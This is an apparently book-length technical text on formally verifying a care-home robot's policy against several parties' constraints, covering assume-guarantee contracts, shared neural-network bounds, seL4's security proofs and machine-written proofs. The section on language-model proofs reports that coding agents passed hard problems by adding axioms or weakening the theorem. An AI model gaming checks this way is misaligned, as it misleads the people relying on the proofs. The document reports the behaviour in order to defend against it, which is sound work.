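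A driver for a Siemens telephone device shows why it helps to decide during the run which rules to check together. Three of its rules took 110, 25 and 18 seconds to check separately, or 153 seconds in total. Checking all three together took 3,200 seconds, 21 times as long. Tests on pairs would not have predicted this, because checking any two together took at most about 1.7 times as long as checking them separately.

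Apel and colleagues compared the strategies on 250 modules for which at least two rules were relevant:

| Method | Analysis time | Average speed-up per module | Results lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule at a time | 53 hours | 1 | – |
| All rules together, none dropped | 97 hours | 5.2 | 196 |
| Combined strategy | 33 hours | 5.2 | 16 |

Checking all rules together was faster for 80% of the modules, but a few hard modules reached the time limit, which nearly doubled the total time. The average speed-up doesn't reflect this because it weights every module equally, however long it takes.

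On all 4,336 modules, the combined strategy reduced the total time, including preparation, from 400 to 130 hours and lost 0.4% of the results. But only 1,989 of these modules had any relevant rules, and checking irrelevant rules together takes especially little time. On the 250 modules, the total time fell from 60 to 25 hours, which is probably a better guide for a system where every party's constraint is relevant. The tool rebuilt the state space each time it started on a new set of rules, so more reuse might save further time.

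The measurements for just-assume verification, grouping by cones and the Linux rules all predate 2025. Current tools may finish the individual checks faster, which could make sharing work between them either more or less worthwhile.

### Sharing bounds for a neural policy

If a policy network has too many possible inputs for a table, the verifier has to calculate bounds on each layer's possible outputs. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) reuses such bounds between related questions about one network. One example is whether an image classifier keeps its answer when an attacker changes a 2 × 2 pixel patch. The patch can be in 729 positions on a 28 × 28 pixel image, and each requires a proof.

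The verifier first creates a template, which is a range of values for every neuron in some intermediate layer, and proves that all values within these ranges lead to the correct answer. For each patch position, it then calculates bounds only up to that layer. If the bounds lie inside the template, the proof is complete, because the template's proof already covers the remaining layers. Otherwise the verifier continues through those layers as usual, so a failed match wastes only the time spent on the comparison.

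The bounds can match even when the original inputs are quite different. For a digit classifier with five layers, Fischer and colleagues compared patches with small changes to every pixel of the same image. At the first layer, the bounds for the small changes contained those for 61% of the sampled patches, and at the fifth layer, 83%. Later layers produce more matches but leave less work to save. If all layers take equal time and we ignore the time for creating and comparing templates, the speed-up for a template at layer k of L, with a fraction ρ of matches, is

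1 / (ρ · k/L + 1 − ρ)

In a seven-layer network, a template at layer 2 that matches 80% of the cases gives a 2.3x speed-up, while one at layer 5 that matches 90% gives only 1.3x. Networks that read a small area of the image at a time, as many camera networks do, are less suitable because matches may appear only in their later layers.

With several parties, the verifier has to prove the template for each party's condition, because a template that guarantees "the camera stays off" doesn't establish whether the robot moves towards the caller. However, if the resident's and the nurse's conditions cover the same inputs, the verifier can calculate the bounds once and check the outputs against both conditions.

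Current verifiers also reuse work within a single question. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes how the best tools split a question into smaller cases, as SABRE does, and bound many cases in parallel. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) stores bounds from the first pass and uses them to choose the next split. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) derives extra conditions from an initial search and uses them to bound later cases. Sharing these results between parties is probably harder than sharing the first set of bounds, because a split that tightens the bounds for the resident's condition may barely tighten those for the nurse's.

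## Contracts and assume-guarantee reasoning

Assume-guarantee reasoning divides the system into components and checks each one separately. A verifier can combine it with the splitting rule, which divides the requirement into one check per party but still covers the whole system in each check. With four parties and two components, using both gives up to eight small checks instead of four large ones.

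Suppose the care-home robot's policy has two components, a planner that decides where the robot goes and a motion controller that drives it there. Each component, together with the part of the care home it deals with, has 100 states, so the closed system has 100 × 100 = 10,000 states.

### The basic rule

The planner orders a trip within 2 steps of every call. Whether the robot then meets the nurse's 5-step deadline depends on the motion controller. The verifier therefore checks the planner under an assumption A, that the robot arrives within 3 steps of every order, and checks separately that the motion controller satisfies A. If P is the nurse's constraint, the rule that Metzler, Wehrheim and Wonisch (2008) give looks like this:

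- First check: ⟨A⟩ planner ⟨P⟩
- Second check: ⟨true⟩ controller ⟨A⟩
- Conclusion: ⟨true⟩ planner ∥ controller ⟨P⟩

The first line means that the planner satisfies P in any environment that satisfies A. "True" stands for no assumption, and ∥ means that the two components run together.

To prove the rule, let R_p and R_c be the sets of runs that the planner and the controller permit. The combined system can produce only runs that both permit, R_p ∩ R_c. The second check shows that R_c ⊆ A, and the first shows that R_p ∩ A ⊆ P. Therefore

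R_p ∩ R_c ⊆ R_p ∩ A ⊆ P

A monitor for A needs 5 states if only one order is open at a time, two fewer than the nurse's monitor because the deadline is two steps shorter. The controller's check covers at most 100 × 5 = 500 combinations. In the planner's check, the monitor for A replaces the controller, so there are at most 100 × 5 × 7 = 3,500 combinations. Together, the two checks cover at most 4,000 combinations, compared with 70,000 for the whole system.

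Assume-guarantee reasoning works only if the policy has parts that communicate through a few signals. A single neural network that turns camera images into wheel speeds has no such parts, such as a planner, to check separately.

### When each component relies on the other

Suppose the motion controller guarantees on-time arrival only if the planner doesn't change the destination during the trip, and the planner guarantees a fixed destination only while the trip isn't late. Each component's guarantee is the other's assumption, so neither component can be checked first and the basic rule doesn't apply.

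The circular argument is still sound if each component reacts with a delay. The controller must be on time up to step n whenever the planner has behaved up to step n − 1, and the same must hold with the roles reversed. The first-failure argument behind just-assume verification then applies to the components instead of the parties' constraints. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) uses specifications of this kind, in which the guarantee holds for at least one step longer than the assumption.

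If both components could react within the same step, the planner could change the destination because the trip had just become late, and the trip could become late because the planner had just changed the destination, so each failure would excuse the other. *Decomposing Formal Specifications Into Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Hierarchical System Design* shows that schemes that treat all components alike can avoid circular dependence only by using both the delay and Moore components, whose outputs never depend on inputs from the same step.

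As in just-assume verification, this argument does not apply to guarantees with no deadline. If the planner and the controller each guarantee to send a signal eventually, provided that the other eventually does, both guarantees hold even if neither ever sends one.

### Contracts, composition and conjunction

A contract expresses such a promise as a pair (A, G), where A is the set of runs that satisfy the assumption and G is the set of runs that satisfy the guarantee. A component with runs R implements the contract if R ∩ A ⊆ G, so the contract doesn't constrain runs that violate the assumption. Replacing G with G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of runs outside A, gives the contract's saturated form. The same components implement the saturated form, and the condition becomes R ⊆ G ∪ ¬A.

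In *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), one saturated contract refines another if its assumptions are no stronger and its guarantees are no weaker. A motion controller guaranteed to arrive within 2 steps can therefore replace one guaranteed to arrive within 3, and the planner's proof still holds.

Benveniste and co-authors define three operations for combining contracts in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007). Parallel composition, or composition for short, joins the contracts of different components into one for the whole system. The greatest lower bound, also called conjunction, joins several contracts for the same component, each of which describes one viewpoint, such as timing or safety. Fusion is for cases that suit neither, such as contracts that share local variables. For saturated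 contracts, composition and conjunction have the same guarantee and differ only in the assumption:

| Operation | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) | G₁ ∩ G₂ |
| Conjunction | A₁ ∪ A₂ | G₁ ∩ G₂ |

The environment of a composition must satisfy both components' assumptions, except where the components' own guarantees ensure them. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) explains that, under the second part of the formula, a run may violate an assumption if the combined guarantees already rule that run out. The planner assumes that trips take at most 3 steps, and the controller guarantees this without assuming anything. Every run that violates the planner's assumption also violates the controller's guarantee, so the composition assumes nothing and guarantees the nurse's deadline.

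### The nurse's and the insurer's contracts

Parties who share one robot need conjunction, because their contracts are viewpoints on the same component. These formulas deal with sets of runs, so the insurer's 1% limit does not fit them directly. Suppose the insurer instead accepts a rule for the robot's behaviour that keeps collisions rare enough:

- The nurse assumes that at most one call is open at a time. The robot guarantees to answer within 5 steps.
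- The insurer assumes that people in the corridors walk and never run. The robot guarantees to stand still whenever a person is within reach.

The assumption of the conjunction is the union, so it covers every run on which at least one party's assumption holds. The saturated guarantee then works out as follows:

| One call at a time | Nobody runs | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Answer within 5 steps and stand still near people |
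| Yes | No | Answer within 5 steps |
| No | Yes | Stand still near people |
| No | No | Nothing |

Another way to combine contracts is merging, which intersects their assumptions. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) uses it for viewpoints that must be enforced simultaneously. A merged contract binds the robot only in the first row, where both parties' assumptions hold, so the robot would not have to meet the nurse's deadline whenever a visitor's child ran down the corridor. The loss grows with the number of parties. If twenty parties' assumptions each hold on 95% of days, independently, a merged contract binds the robot on only 36% of days, while a conjunction protects each party on the 95% of days when its own assumptions hold.

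The conjunction can be impossible to implement even if each contract can be implemented on its own. Suppose one resident calls while another stands chatting beside the robot for six steps. Both assumptions hold, and a robot that served only the nurse could drive carefully past, while one that served only the insurer could wait, but no robot can do both. The formula for the conjunction still produces a contract, and its guarantee isn't empty, since both guarantees hold on a day with no calls. Showing that a component can implement this contract requires a realizability check, such as the one Mavridou, Katis and colleagues (2021) describe in *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts*.

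The nurse could resolve the conflict by also assuming that nobody blocks the robot for more than one step, but then she would lose her guarantee in crowded corridors. The insurer could instead let the robot move past people at very low speed, and the mathematics doesn't determine which of them should compromise.

For a fixed policy, the splitting rule applies to the saturated guarantees, so a verifier can check a conjunction of contracts one at a time. The regulator's constraint is a hyperproperty and needs the richer theory of "hypercontracts".

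### Finding the assumption

Most of the difficulty in assume-guarantee reasoning is in finding the assumption A. If the planner's proof assumed arrival within 4 steps, the robot could answer 6 steps after a call, but the controller might not be able to meet an assumption of 2 steps. A also has to be small. If it describes all 100 states of the controller, the planner's check again covers 100 × 100 × 7 = 70,000 combinations, and the verifier still has to do the other check. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) reported in *You assume, we guarantee* that they had hoped for instant solutions to large verification problems, but found that success depended critically on building suitable abstractions of the components.

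A program can also learn the assumption. Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, use L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by asking questions about it. In simplified form, the search could go like this:

1. The learner proposes "arrival within 4 steps". The planner's check fails, with an order after 2 steps and an arrival after 6. The assumption was too weak.
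2. The learner proposes "arrival within 2 steps". The planner passes, but the controller's check finds a trip of 3 steps.
3. The verifier replays this trip with the planner. The robot answers at step 5, which is on time, so the assumption was too strict.
4. The learner proposes "arrival within 3 steps", and both checks pass.

If the replay in step 3 had produced a late answer, the verifier would have found a real violation. The process resembles abstraction refinement, but the program refines a description of one component's surroundings.

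The verifier has to repeat both checks for each proposal, and the learned automaton can become large. The weakest assumption that works for the planner is more complicated than "within 3 steps", because it allows 4 steps if the planner gave the order after 1 step and 5 if it gave the order at once. An automaton for it has to record the planner's delay. The learner can stop earlier if it finds a simpler assumption that works, but it isn't guaranteed to find one.

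*Automated Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* describes what its authors believe is the first fully automated form of assume-guarantee reasoning for components that rely on each other. A solver looks for the smallest pair of assumptions consistent with all the counterexamples found so far.

### Measured benefits

In *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008), Cobleigh, Avrunin and Lori Clarke tested whether learned assumptions save any work. For a set of systems and properties, they tried every way of dividing each system into two parts, using two verifiers, FLAVERS and LTSA. They then added more copies of repeated tasks to see whether assume-guarantee reasoning could verify systems too large to check whole. It could do so in only a few cases, and then only for systems "a few sizes larger". In a preliminary report, they had already concluded that the result raised doubts about the method's usefulness.

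The study's design makes this a strong negative result. A system with ten tasks can be divided into two groups in 511 ways, and an engineer would normally try one or two of them. The study tried them all, so an unlucky choice of division cannot explain the outcome. However, the study covered only divisions into two parts with automatically generated assumptions. An engineer who already knows that trips take at most 3 steps can use that as the assumption and skip the learning.

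Later results are better for divisions into more parts. Dardik, Porter and Kang (2024), in *Recomposition*, say that automated decomposition has had limited success so far, and cite Cobleigh's work. Their own tool uses no assumptions. It divides a system into components, regroups them, shrinks the state spaces as it combines them, and stops early if some of the components are enough for the proof. They compared it with TLC, a well-known checker that lists every state, on 33 benchmarks with a limit of ten minutes and four threads each:

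| | Recomposition | TLC |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks verified | 32 | 24 |
| Faster than the other tool | 11 | 14 |

The new tool and TLC tied on the other eight. The comparison slightly favors the new tool because it runs TLC as one of its four parallel strategies, but all eight of its additional proofs came from strategies that divide the system. TLC did better on many small benchmarks. With one thread and groupings chosen by hand, the new tool was faster on every benchmark that divided into at least four components.

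In one benchmark, several databases use a protocol to agree on whether to commit a transaction. With ten databases, TLC had checked over 48 million states after an hour without finishing. Checking the components took 92 seconds and at most 261,002 states. A better grouping of the components took 68 seconds although it needed more states, so the number of states does not predict the time exactly.

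*Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) infers a separate invariant for each component, and together these form an invariant for the whole system. Two case studies provide evidence that this can be more efficient than searching for one global invariant, but two cases are not much to generalise from.

Decomposition is hardly worth the effort for a robot with 10,000 states, since a laptop can check the whole system in seconds. It looks more promising for a building with many robots, lifts and doors that interact in simple ways.

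### Contracts with probabilities

Fixing the policy turned the care home model into a Markov chain with no unresolved choices. Verifying the planner alone brings some of those choices back, because the analysis no longer includes the motion controller's exact behaviour. The verifier must check every behaviour that the assumption about the controller allows, including the worst.

Kwiatkowska, Norman, Parker and Qu extended the basic rule to probabilities in 2010, in work that *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) cites. For the insurer, A could be "the robot stops in time whenever the planner orders a stop", over 1,000 steps:

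- First check: if A holds with probability at least 99.5%, the planner avoids collisions with probability at least 99%.
- Second check: the motion controller satisfies A with probability at least 99.5%.

If both checks pass, the complete robot meets the insurer's 1% limit. In the first check, the verifier looks for surroundings in which A holds with probability at least 99.5% and a collision still happens with probability above 1%. The search involves two probabilities at once, so it is a multi-objective problem, which linear programming can solve in time polynomial in the size of the model.

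A simpler argument uses the union bound. If the robot stops late on at most 0.5% of runs, and collides without a late stop on at most 0.4%, then it collides on at most 0.9%.

Multiplying the components' probabilities is riskier. Suppose the robot stops late on 0.5% of runs and someone steps in front of it on 10%. Multiplying these gives an estimate that both happen on 0.05% of runs. But if late stops occur because the corridor is crowded, both could happen on 0.5% of runs, ten times the estimate.

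Probabilistic assumptions are no easier to find than others. *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems* (2012) builds the assumption as an abstraction of one component and adds detail when necessary. More recent work considers models with unknown parameters, and *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) considers models whose probabilities are uncertain. Both kinds of model suit the care home better than models that need exact figures for how often residents step into the robot's path.

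### Contracts for learned components

A contract can turn a question about a neural network into a requirement that engineers can test. Incer and colleagues demonstrate this with Pacti, a tool that calculates with contracts. Their example is a car that approaches a crosswalk and must stop for pedestrians. It has a learned object detector and a conventional controller. The contract for the whole car covers distances *d* from 1 to 10 and requires the controller's safety property for pedestrians to hold with probability at least

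0.99 · (1 − 0.1d)

The controller's contract assumes that the detector recognises at least 60% of pedestrians. If it recognises a fraction *t*, the controller guarantees the safety property with probability at least 1.58t − 0.622. Pacti then computes the quotient, which is the contract that the missing component must satisfy for the whole car to meet its own. Here the quotient requires

t ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d and t ≥ 0.6

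The detector has to recognise about 96% of pedestrians at a distance of 1, about 71% at 5, and only the minimum of 60% at 10. The supplier can test the detector against these figures without knowing how the controller works, and nobody has to analyse the network's neurons.

The result is weaker than a proof about the car, though. Incer and colleagues derived the controller's bound from a range of sampled detection rates, and the supplier can only estimate the detector's rate from test images. An average can also hide systematic errors, so a detector that recognises 96% of pedestrians but misses nearly everyone in a wheelchair might pass. The calculation uses a Markov chain in which the detector gets a new chance at each step, but a real detector that misses someone once may well miss them again in the next image.

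The exact formulas for composition and quotient grow longer with each operation and include internal signals that aren't needed outside the component. Pacti removes these signals and returns a contract that mentions only the component's inputs and outputs. In a composition, the resulting contract may guarantee less than the exact one, but never more. Pacti avoids the circularity problem by rejecting any composition in which two components feed each other and the assumptions of both depend on the signals between them.

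The 2023 version handled linear inequalities but not temporal logic. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) adds contracts in GR(1), a fragment of LTL with conditions that hold at the start, conditions that always hold, and conditions that hold infinitely often. The nurse's deadline fits the second kind. In tests on synthetic contracts, running time depended mainly on the number of signals the tool had to remove and the number of conditions of the third kind. An exact method based on automata was faster when there were few such conditions or many signals to remove, and the new method was faster otherwise.

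Their main example, an emergency braking system, also shows how easily an assumption can be too weak. The car must move infinitely often, but it can move only when there is neither an urgent hazard nor a warning. An earlier version assumed that each signal is off infinitely often. Under that assumption, the signals could alternate forever, with one always on, and the car would never move. Narter and colleagues therefore assume that both signals are off at the same time infinitely often.

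## Adding security theorems to a finished proof: seL4

Suppose engineers have finished proving that the care-home robot's software is correct, and a new party then asks for a guarantee that nobody had in mind during the proof. The developers of the operating-system kernel seL4 made this kind of addition and recorded the effort it took. A kernel controls which programs may use which memory and devices, so one bug in it can undermine every program on the machine. The seL4 team first proved that the kernel's code does what its specification describes, and later proved theorems about security. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports the effort for each.

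The kernel had about 10,000 lines of code by then, and its proofs and specifications had 480,000. The team wrote them in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof that people construct. Unlike a search through states, this method does not need a finite state space.

### From the specification to the C code

The correctness proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification describes the effect of every request that a program can make, but not how the kernel produces it. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The last description is the C code itself. Two refinement proofs link them, each showing that the more detailed description never does anything that the simpler one rules out. In terms of runs:

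R_code ⊆ R_exec ⊆ R_spec

As with the earlier abstractions, a run-by-run constraint that every run in R_spec satisfies therefore holds for the code too, so a new party can prove its constraint without referring to the C code. A later refinement proof, which took about two person-years, extends the chain to the machine code that the processor runs.

A verification tool usually builds an abstraction for one constraint or a few. The abstract specification of seL4 describes everything the kernel does, so it can also serve parties whose requirements nobody had foreseen. It can't serve all of them because, like any abstraction, it omits some details. A neural policy usually has no such specification, so someone would have to write one and prove that the network follows it.

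### The price of each theorem

The team proved three security properties of the abstract specification. Integrity means a program cannot change data without authorisation. Authority confinement means a program cannot acquire more rights than the system's owner has allowed. Confidentiality means a program cannot learn information without authorisation.

| Work | Person-months |
|---|---|
| Correctness: general tools and libraries | 108 |
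| Correctness: the two specifications | 7 |
| Correctness: the two refinement proofs | 132 |
| Integrity and authority confinement | 7.4 |
| Confidentiality: changes to the scheduler | 1.8 |
| Confidentiality: deterministic specification and repaired proofs | 18.5 |
| Confidentiality: the theorem itself | 20.4 |

The correctness proof took about 20.5 person-years, including 11 for the proofs specific to seL4. These figures are conservative estimates, whereas the team tracked the effort for the security theorems week by week. Integrity and authority confinement together took about 6% as long as the two refinement proofs. Klein and colleagues estimate that a proof directly on the C code would have taken about ten times as long, but nobody has tried it. They expect that a team using the same method on a new kernel could finish the correctness proof in 6 person-years, since the tools now exist.

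The simpler model only partly explains why integrity took little effort to prove. Most of the work on correctness had gone into invariants, which took 80% of the effort in the larger refinement proof. The team proved more than 150 of them, including that every reference the kernel may use points to an object of the right type. The theorem on authority confinement assumes the kernel's general invariants, which the correctness proof had already established. The later proof could therefore build on existing results, much as hardware verifiers reuse clauses.

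The security theorems also help to rule out bugs in the specification, which an implementation proof can leave in place. Klein and colleagues imagine a cynic who objects that such a proof only shows that the code has no more bugs than the specification. For example, a specification could let one program overwrite another's data, and correct code could then do so too, but the integrity proof rules this out.

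### Why confidentiality cost more

Proving confidentiality took 40.7 person-months, more than five times the effort of proving integrity and authority confinement. Half of that effort, 20.3 person-months, went into changing the system and its specification and repairing finished proofs.

The scheduler, which decides which program runs next, could leak information between programs. If one program's activity affected when another ran, the second could learn something about the first. The team changed the scheduler so that its decisions no longer leaked information this way. The security proofs required only one other change to the C code, a minor one to simplify the verification.

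The larger problem was that the abstract specification left some choices open. This is harmless for a run-by-run constraint, because the proof covers every choice. But confidentiality is a hyperproperty, and open choices cause trouble when a constraint compares runs. Suppose two residents ring at the same moment, and the robot's specification allows it to answer either one first. The order must not reveal who can pay. The two forms of the regulator's constraint then go wrong in opposite ways:

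- The specification fails the strict form, which compares every pair of runs, because two runs can differ simply through the open choice. The code may still be fair, for example if it always answers the lower room number first.
- The specification passes the weak form, which asks only for some matching run, because both orders are always possible. But the code may still answer the paying resident first.

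Removing the choice solves both problems. If the specification requires the robot to answer the lower room number first, the verifier can prove the strict form on the specification, and the proof carries over to the code. However, the refinement proof must also show that the code follows this order.

The seL4 team had to do the same on a larger scale. By November 2011, its confidentiality proof covered the kernel except for the parts where programs could observe the outcome of a choice the specification left open. The team then spent about ten months making the specification deterministic and finished the theorem in November 2012.

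Even without this rework, the confidentiality theorem took almost three times as long as integrity and authority confinement. The need to compare runs may be the main reason, but two results are too few to rule out other differences between the theorems. A team that knew from the start it had to prove confidentiality could have written a deterministic specification first, and would probably have avoided much of the 18.5 person-months. Parties whose constraints compare runs should therefore state them before the correctness proof begins, even if the verifier proves them last.

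### One theorem for every configuration

The integrity and confidentiality theorems do not describe one particular computer with a particular set of programs. They contain a variable *p* for the access-control policy, a table of what each group of programs may do to every other group. (This is not a policy in the sense of a rule by which an AI system acts.) Write within(p, s) if no program in state *s* has more authority than *p* gives it. Authority confinement then says that every step of the kernel preserves this condition:

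within(p, s) and s → s′ imply within(p, s′)

The theorem holds for every well-formed *p*, which means that *p* meets three conditions:

- The group of the program that is currently running does not have complete control over any other group.
- No group may pass rights on to another group.
- Every group has full authority over itself.

Someone who sets up a new system has to check only these conditions and the starting state. For twenty groups, the table has 20 × 20 = 400 entries, which a computer can check in well under a second. Nobody has to revisit the proof, which took 7.4 person-months. To help with the starting state, the team developed a language for describing configurations and a program that sets up the system to match at startup.

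The condition on control applies only to the program that is running. A trusted program can therefore have more authority than the theorem allows, but someone has to prove separately that it does not abuse that authority.

While working on the confidentiality proof, the team found many channels through which information could leak, including object deletion and interrupt delivery. Some surprised people who had worked on the kernel for years. The theorem also requires a configuration that closes these channels. Klein and colleagues remark that the proof made seL4 no more secure than before, apart from the changes to the code. But users learned from it which configurations are safe.

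The care home's regulator could use such a theorem. Suppose the robot's computer runs the billing software in one group and the planner in another, and the configuration allows no information to flow from billing to the planner. The planner then cannot use the billing records to favour residents who pay. The regulator still has to rule out other sources of this information, because a camera image of an expensive watch may reveal who can pay. The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the hardware.

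The same idea applies to constraints that share a form. If twenty residents each want the camera off in their own room, a verifier can prove one theorem in which the room is a variable. When another resident moves in, the verifier only has to check that her room meets the theorem's conditions. A different kind of requirement needs a new theorem.

### What the proofs cover today

In 2014, the verified versions of seL4 ran only on two generations of Arm processors. The seL4 project now lists verified versions for Arm, RISC-V and Intel on an undated page about its proofs. Every verified version has a proof of functional correctness for its C code. Proofs of the machine code, of security and of correct initialisation exist only for some versions. A party that needs confidentiality must therefore check that the security proof covers the version for its hardware.

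The project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since the team finished the proof in 2009. Developers have found defects in unverified versions, such as those that run on several processor cores. They have also found small defects in parts of verified versions that the proofs assume to be correct, including the code that starts the kernel. The project reported these results itself, but they are consistent with the theorems.

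### Proofs written by language models

The effort figures for seL4 date from when people wrote such proofs by hand. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 wrote most of the proofs for 37 published algorithms. Dafny is a programming language whose verifier checks each proof step with an SMT solver. A person first reviews and approves the formal statement of what the algorithm should do. The model then proposes invariants, tests them on random inputs, writes lemmas (smaller facts that the main proof uses) and revises the proof until the verifier accepts it.

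The finished files contain more than 74,000 lines and over 2,300 lemmas. According to the records, 19 of the 37 algorithms took one day to go from their first version to their first complete proof, and five took more than 90 days. These calendar-day counts include long periods when nothing happened, so they are a poor measure of difficulty. The largest proof, with 9,731 lines, took 14 days, while one with 274 lines took 55.

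For one difficult algorithm, which matches pairs in a graph, the person only chose the problem and monitored progress. The model had a human-written Isabelle proof to learn from. The algorithms were generally well known and probably appeared in the model's training data. Wesselink and colleagues made no controlled comparison with people, so their results do not show how many of seL4's 11 person-years a model would save today. Their attempt to verify a related, harder algorithm was still unfinished at 16,658 lines.

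The solver ran out of time because too many facts were in scope at once, which was often a bigger difficulty than the mathematics. In one proof, hiding definitions and moving arguments into separate lemmas removed 36 timeouts and cut the solver's work by 93%. A file that states every party's constraint in full could cause the same problem, so each proof should probably have only the definitions it needs in scope.

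Machine-written proofs also make it more important to protect the theorem's statement. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) observed coding agents that "solved" hard problems by adding an axiom or weakening the theorem. Wesselink and colleagues lock the approved statement and every definition it depends on, because a change to the definition of "consent" could weaken a constraint without changing its text.

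Yao and colleagues measured the dollar cost of proofs by their system, CoCo-Prover, in which several agents divide the work of writing proofs for the theorem prover Lean. With GPT-5.6 Terra, it proved all 161 problems in one collection for about $100, or 62 cents each, and all 189 in another for $1.30 each. Each of these problems concerns a single function. On tasks from whole software projects, where many proofs depend on shared definitions, it solved at most 26 of 43, using Gemini 3.5 Flash, while general coding agents solved at most three. Proofs about small, separate programs have become cheap, but proofs about large systems like seL4 are still much harder.

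### One lemma for many proofs

Yao and colleagues also analyse when proofs should share a lemma. Suppose K proofs all need the same lemma, which costs c to prove, and finishing proof i then costs d_i. The total depends on whether the prover keeps the lemma:

| Strategy | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Prove the lemma once and share it | c + d_1 + … + d_K |
| Prove the lemma again each time | K·c + d_1 + … + d_K |

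If twenty parties need a lemma that takes 10 units of work to prove, and each then needs 1 more unit to finish, sharing the lemma reduces the total from 220 units to 30. If the lemma takes 1 unit and each party needs 10 more to finish, the total falls only from 220 to 201. Sharing reduces the total by a factor close to K, the number of parties, only when the lemma contains almost all of the work.

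This comparison is calculated from two assumed strategies, not measured. In an experiment with 30 problems, switching off the agent that proposes lemmas raised the total cost by 41.6% and reduced the number solved from 30 to 27. But the lemmas helped with different parts of a single problem, so the experiment does not show how much separate parties would save.

A useful lemma may also seem too expensive to each party on its own. In one of the paper's examples, two goals each cost 5 to prove directly, while a lemma that settles both costs 6 instead of the combined 10. If the nurse and the resident each need one goal and pay for their own proof without coordinating, neither has a reason to pay for the lemma. To share it, someone has to look at the whole list of constraints, and the parties have to agree on how to divide the cost. Failed attempts also cost money, including attempts to prove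 a lemma that turns out to be false.

The correctness proof of seL4 works like a large shared lemma. If we take the team's estimate literally, proving integrity directly on the C code would have taken 74 person-months. The refinement proofs took 132, and each theorem of this kind then takes 7.4. Direct proof is therefore less work for one theorem, but for two the totals are almost equal, at 148 person-months for direct proofs and 146.8 with refinement. If we also count the general tools and the specifications, refinement is less work from the fourth theorem on. These thresholds are rough, because they rest on an estimate and assume that every new theorem is as easy as integrity. They also leave out the value of the correctness proof itself, which the seL4 team wanted anyway.

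## Re-verification when one party changes its constraint

After the verifier has proved that the policy satisfies every party's constraint, a party may change its constraint. The nurse might find that 5 steps is stricter than she needs, or too slow for residents who tend to fall. How much work this causes depends mainly on whether the old constraint implies the new one and whether the policy can stay as it is.

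### A procedure for changes

If the policy satisfied a run-by-run constraint before the change, the verifier can proceed like this:

1. Test whether the old constraint implies the new one. If it does, the old proof and the implication together prove the new constraint.
2. If it doesn't, check whether the old invariant contains any state that the new constraint forbids. If it contains none, it proves the new constraint too. Otherwise, try to strengthen it by showing that the system cannot reach those states.
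3. If the new constraint mentions facts that the party's abstract model leaves out, refine the abstraction before checking.
4. If the check finds a real violation, either the party gives way or the manufacturer changes the policy, which reopens every party's result.

When the nurse moves her limit from 5 steps to 6, the implication test alone is enough. The monitor for 5 steps has 7 states and the monitor for 6 has 8, so the test covers at most 56 combinations, compared with up to 80,000 for a new check against the policy. The same kind of test can compare two versions of a cloud access policy written in Amazon's Cedar language.

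Tightening the limit from 5 steps to 4 takes more work, because some runs may satisfy the old limit and violate the new one. The old invariant is a set of pairs, each with a state of the closed system and a state of the nurse's monitor. It has at most 60,000 pairs, since none contains "failed". Under the new limit, a call that has waited 4 steps without an answer is also a violation, so the verifier searches the set for pairs with such a call. If the set lists exactly the pairs that the system can reach, the policy meets the new limit if the search finds none and violates it otherwise.

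A more compact invariant may contain pairs that never occur. Suppose the old invariant was "the time a call has waited plus the time the robot still needs is at most 5". This allows a call that has waited 4 steps when the robot still needs one more. The verifier can try to replace 5 with 4, which works if the robot never needs more than 4 steps when a call begins. But in the earlier example with a planner and a motion controller, the planner sometimes orders the trip after 2 steps and the trip takes 3, so the robot answers at step 5 and the policy violates the new limit of 4.

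The manufacturer might respond by making the planner order every trip within 1 step. The other parties' constraints would then need to be checked again, since a robot that sets out sooner may meet more people in the corridor. Checking all four constraints from the beginning could take about 110 million steps, nearly all of them for the regulator, although only the nurse wanted a change.

The third step of the procedure would apply if the nurse wanted 4 steps at night and 5 during the day. Adding the predicate "it is night" to her abstract model raises its limit from 8 states to 16. If the world model has no clock, someone has to add one and validate it. The resident can keep the old proof only if the extended model has no new runs when the clock is ignored. The insurer also needs the probabilities to stay the same.

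The verifier can avoid some of this work by recording exact results instead of pass-or-fail verdicts. If it has stored a collision probability of 0.4%, it can compare any new limit from the insurer with that number. It can likewise check any change to the nurse's deadline against the longest wait on any run, as long as the policy stays the same.

### Recording what each proof used

To know which results a change affects, the verifier needs a record of what each proof used: parts of the policy and the world model, lemmas, and other parties' constraints. For the care home, part of the record might look like this:

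| Result | What the proof used | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | Camera behaviour; the visitor's ban on filming in the corridor | A change to either |
| Nurse | The planner; the controller's guarantee to arrive within 3 steps | A new planner or a weaker guarantee |
| Daughter | The nurse's deadline, which implies her 10-step limit | A change to either deadline |
| Insurer | All transition probabilities | Any change to the policy or the world model |

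Replacing the planner does not invalidate the controller's proof, because that proof did not use the planner. If the nurse's deadline moves to 6 steps or to 4, meeting it still guarantees meeting the daughter's.

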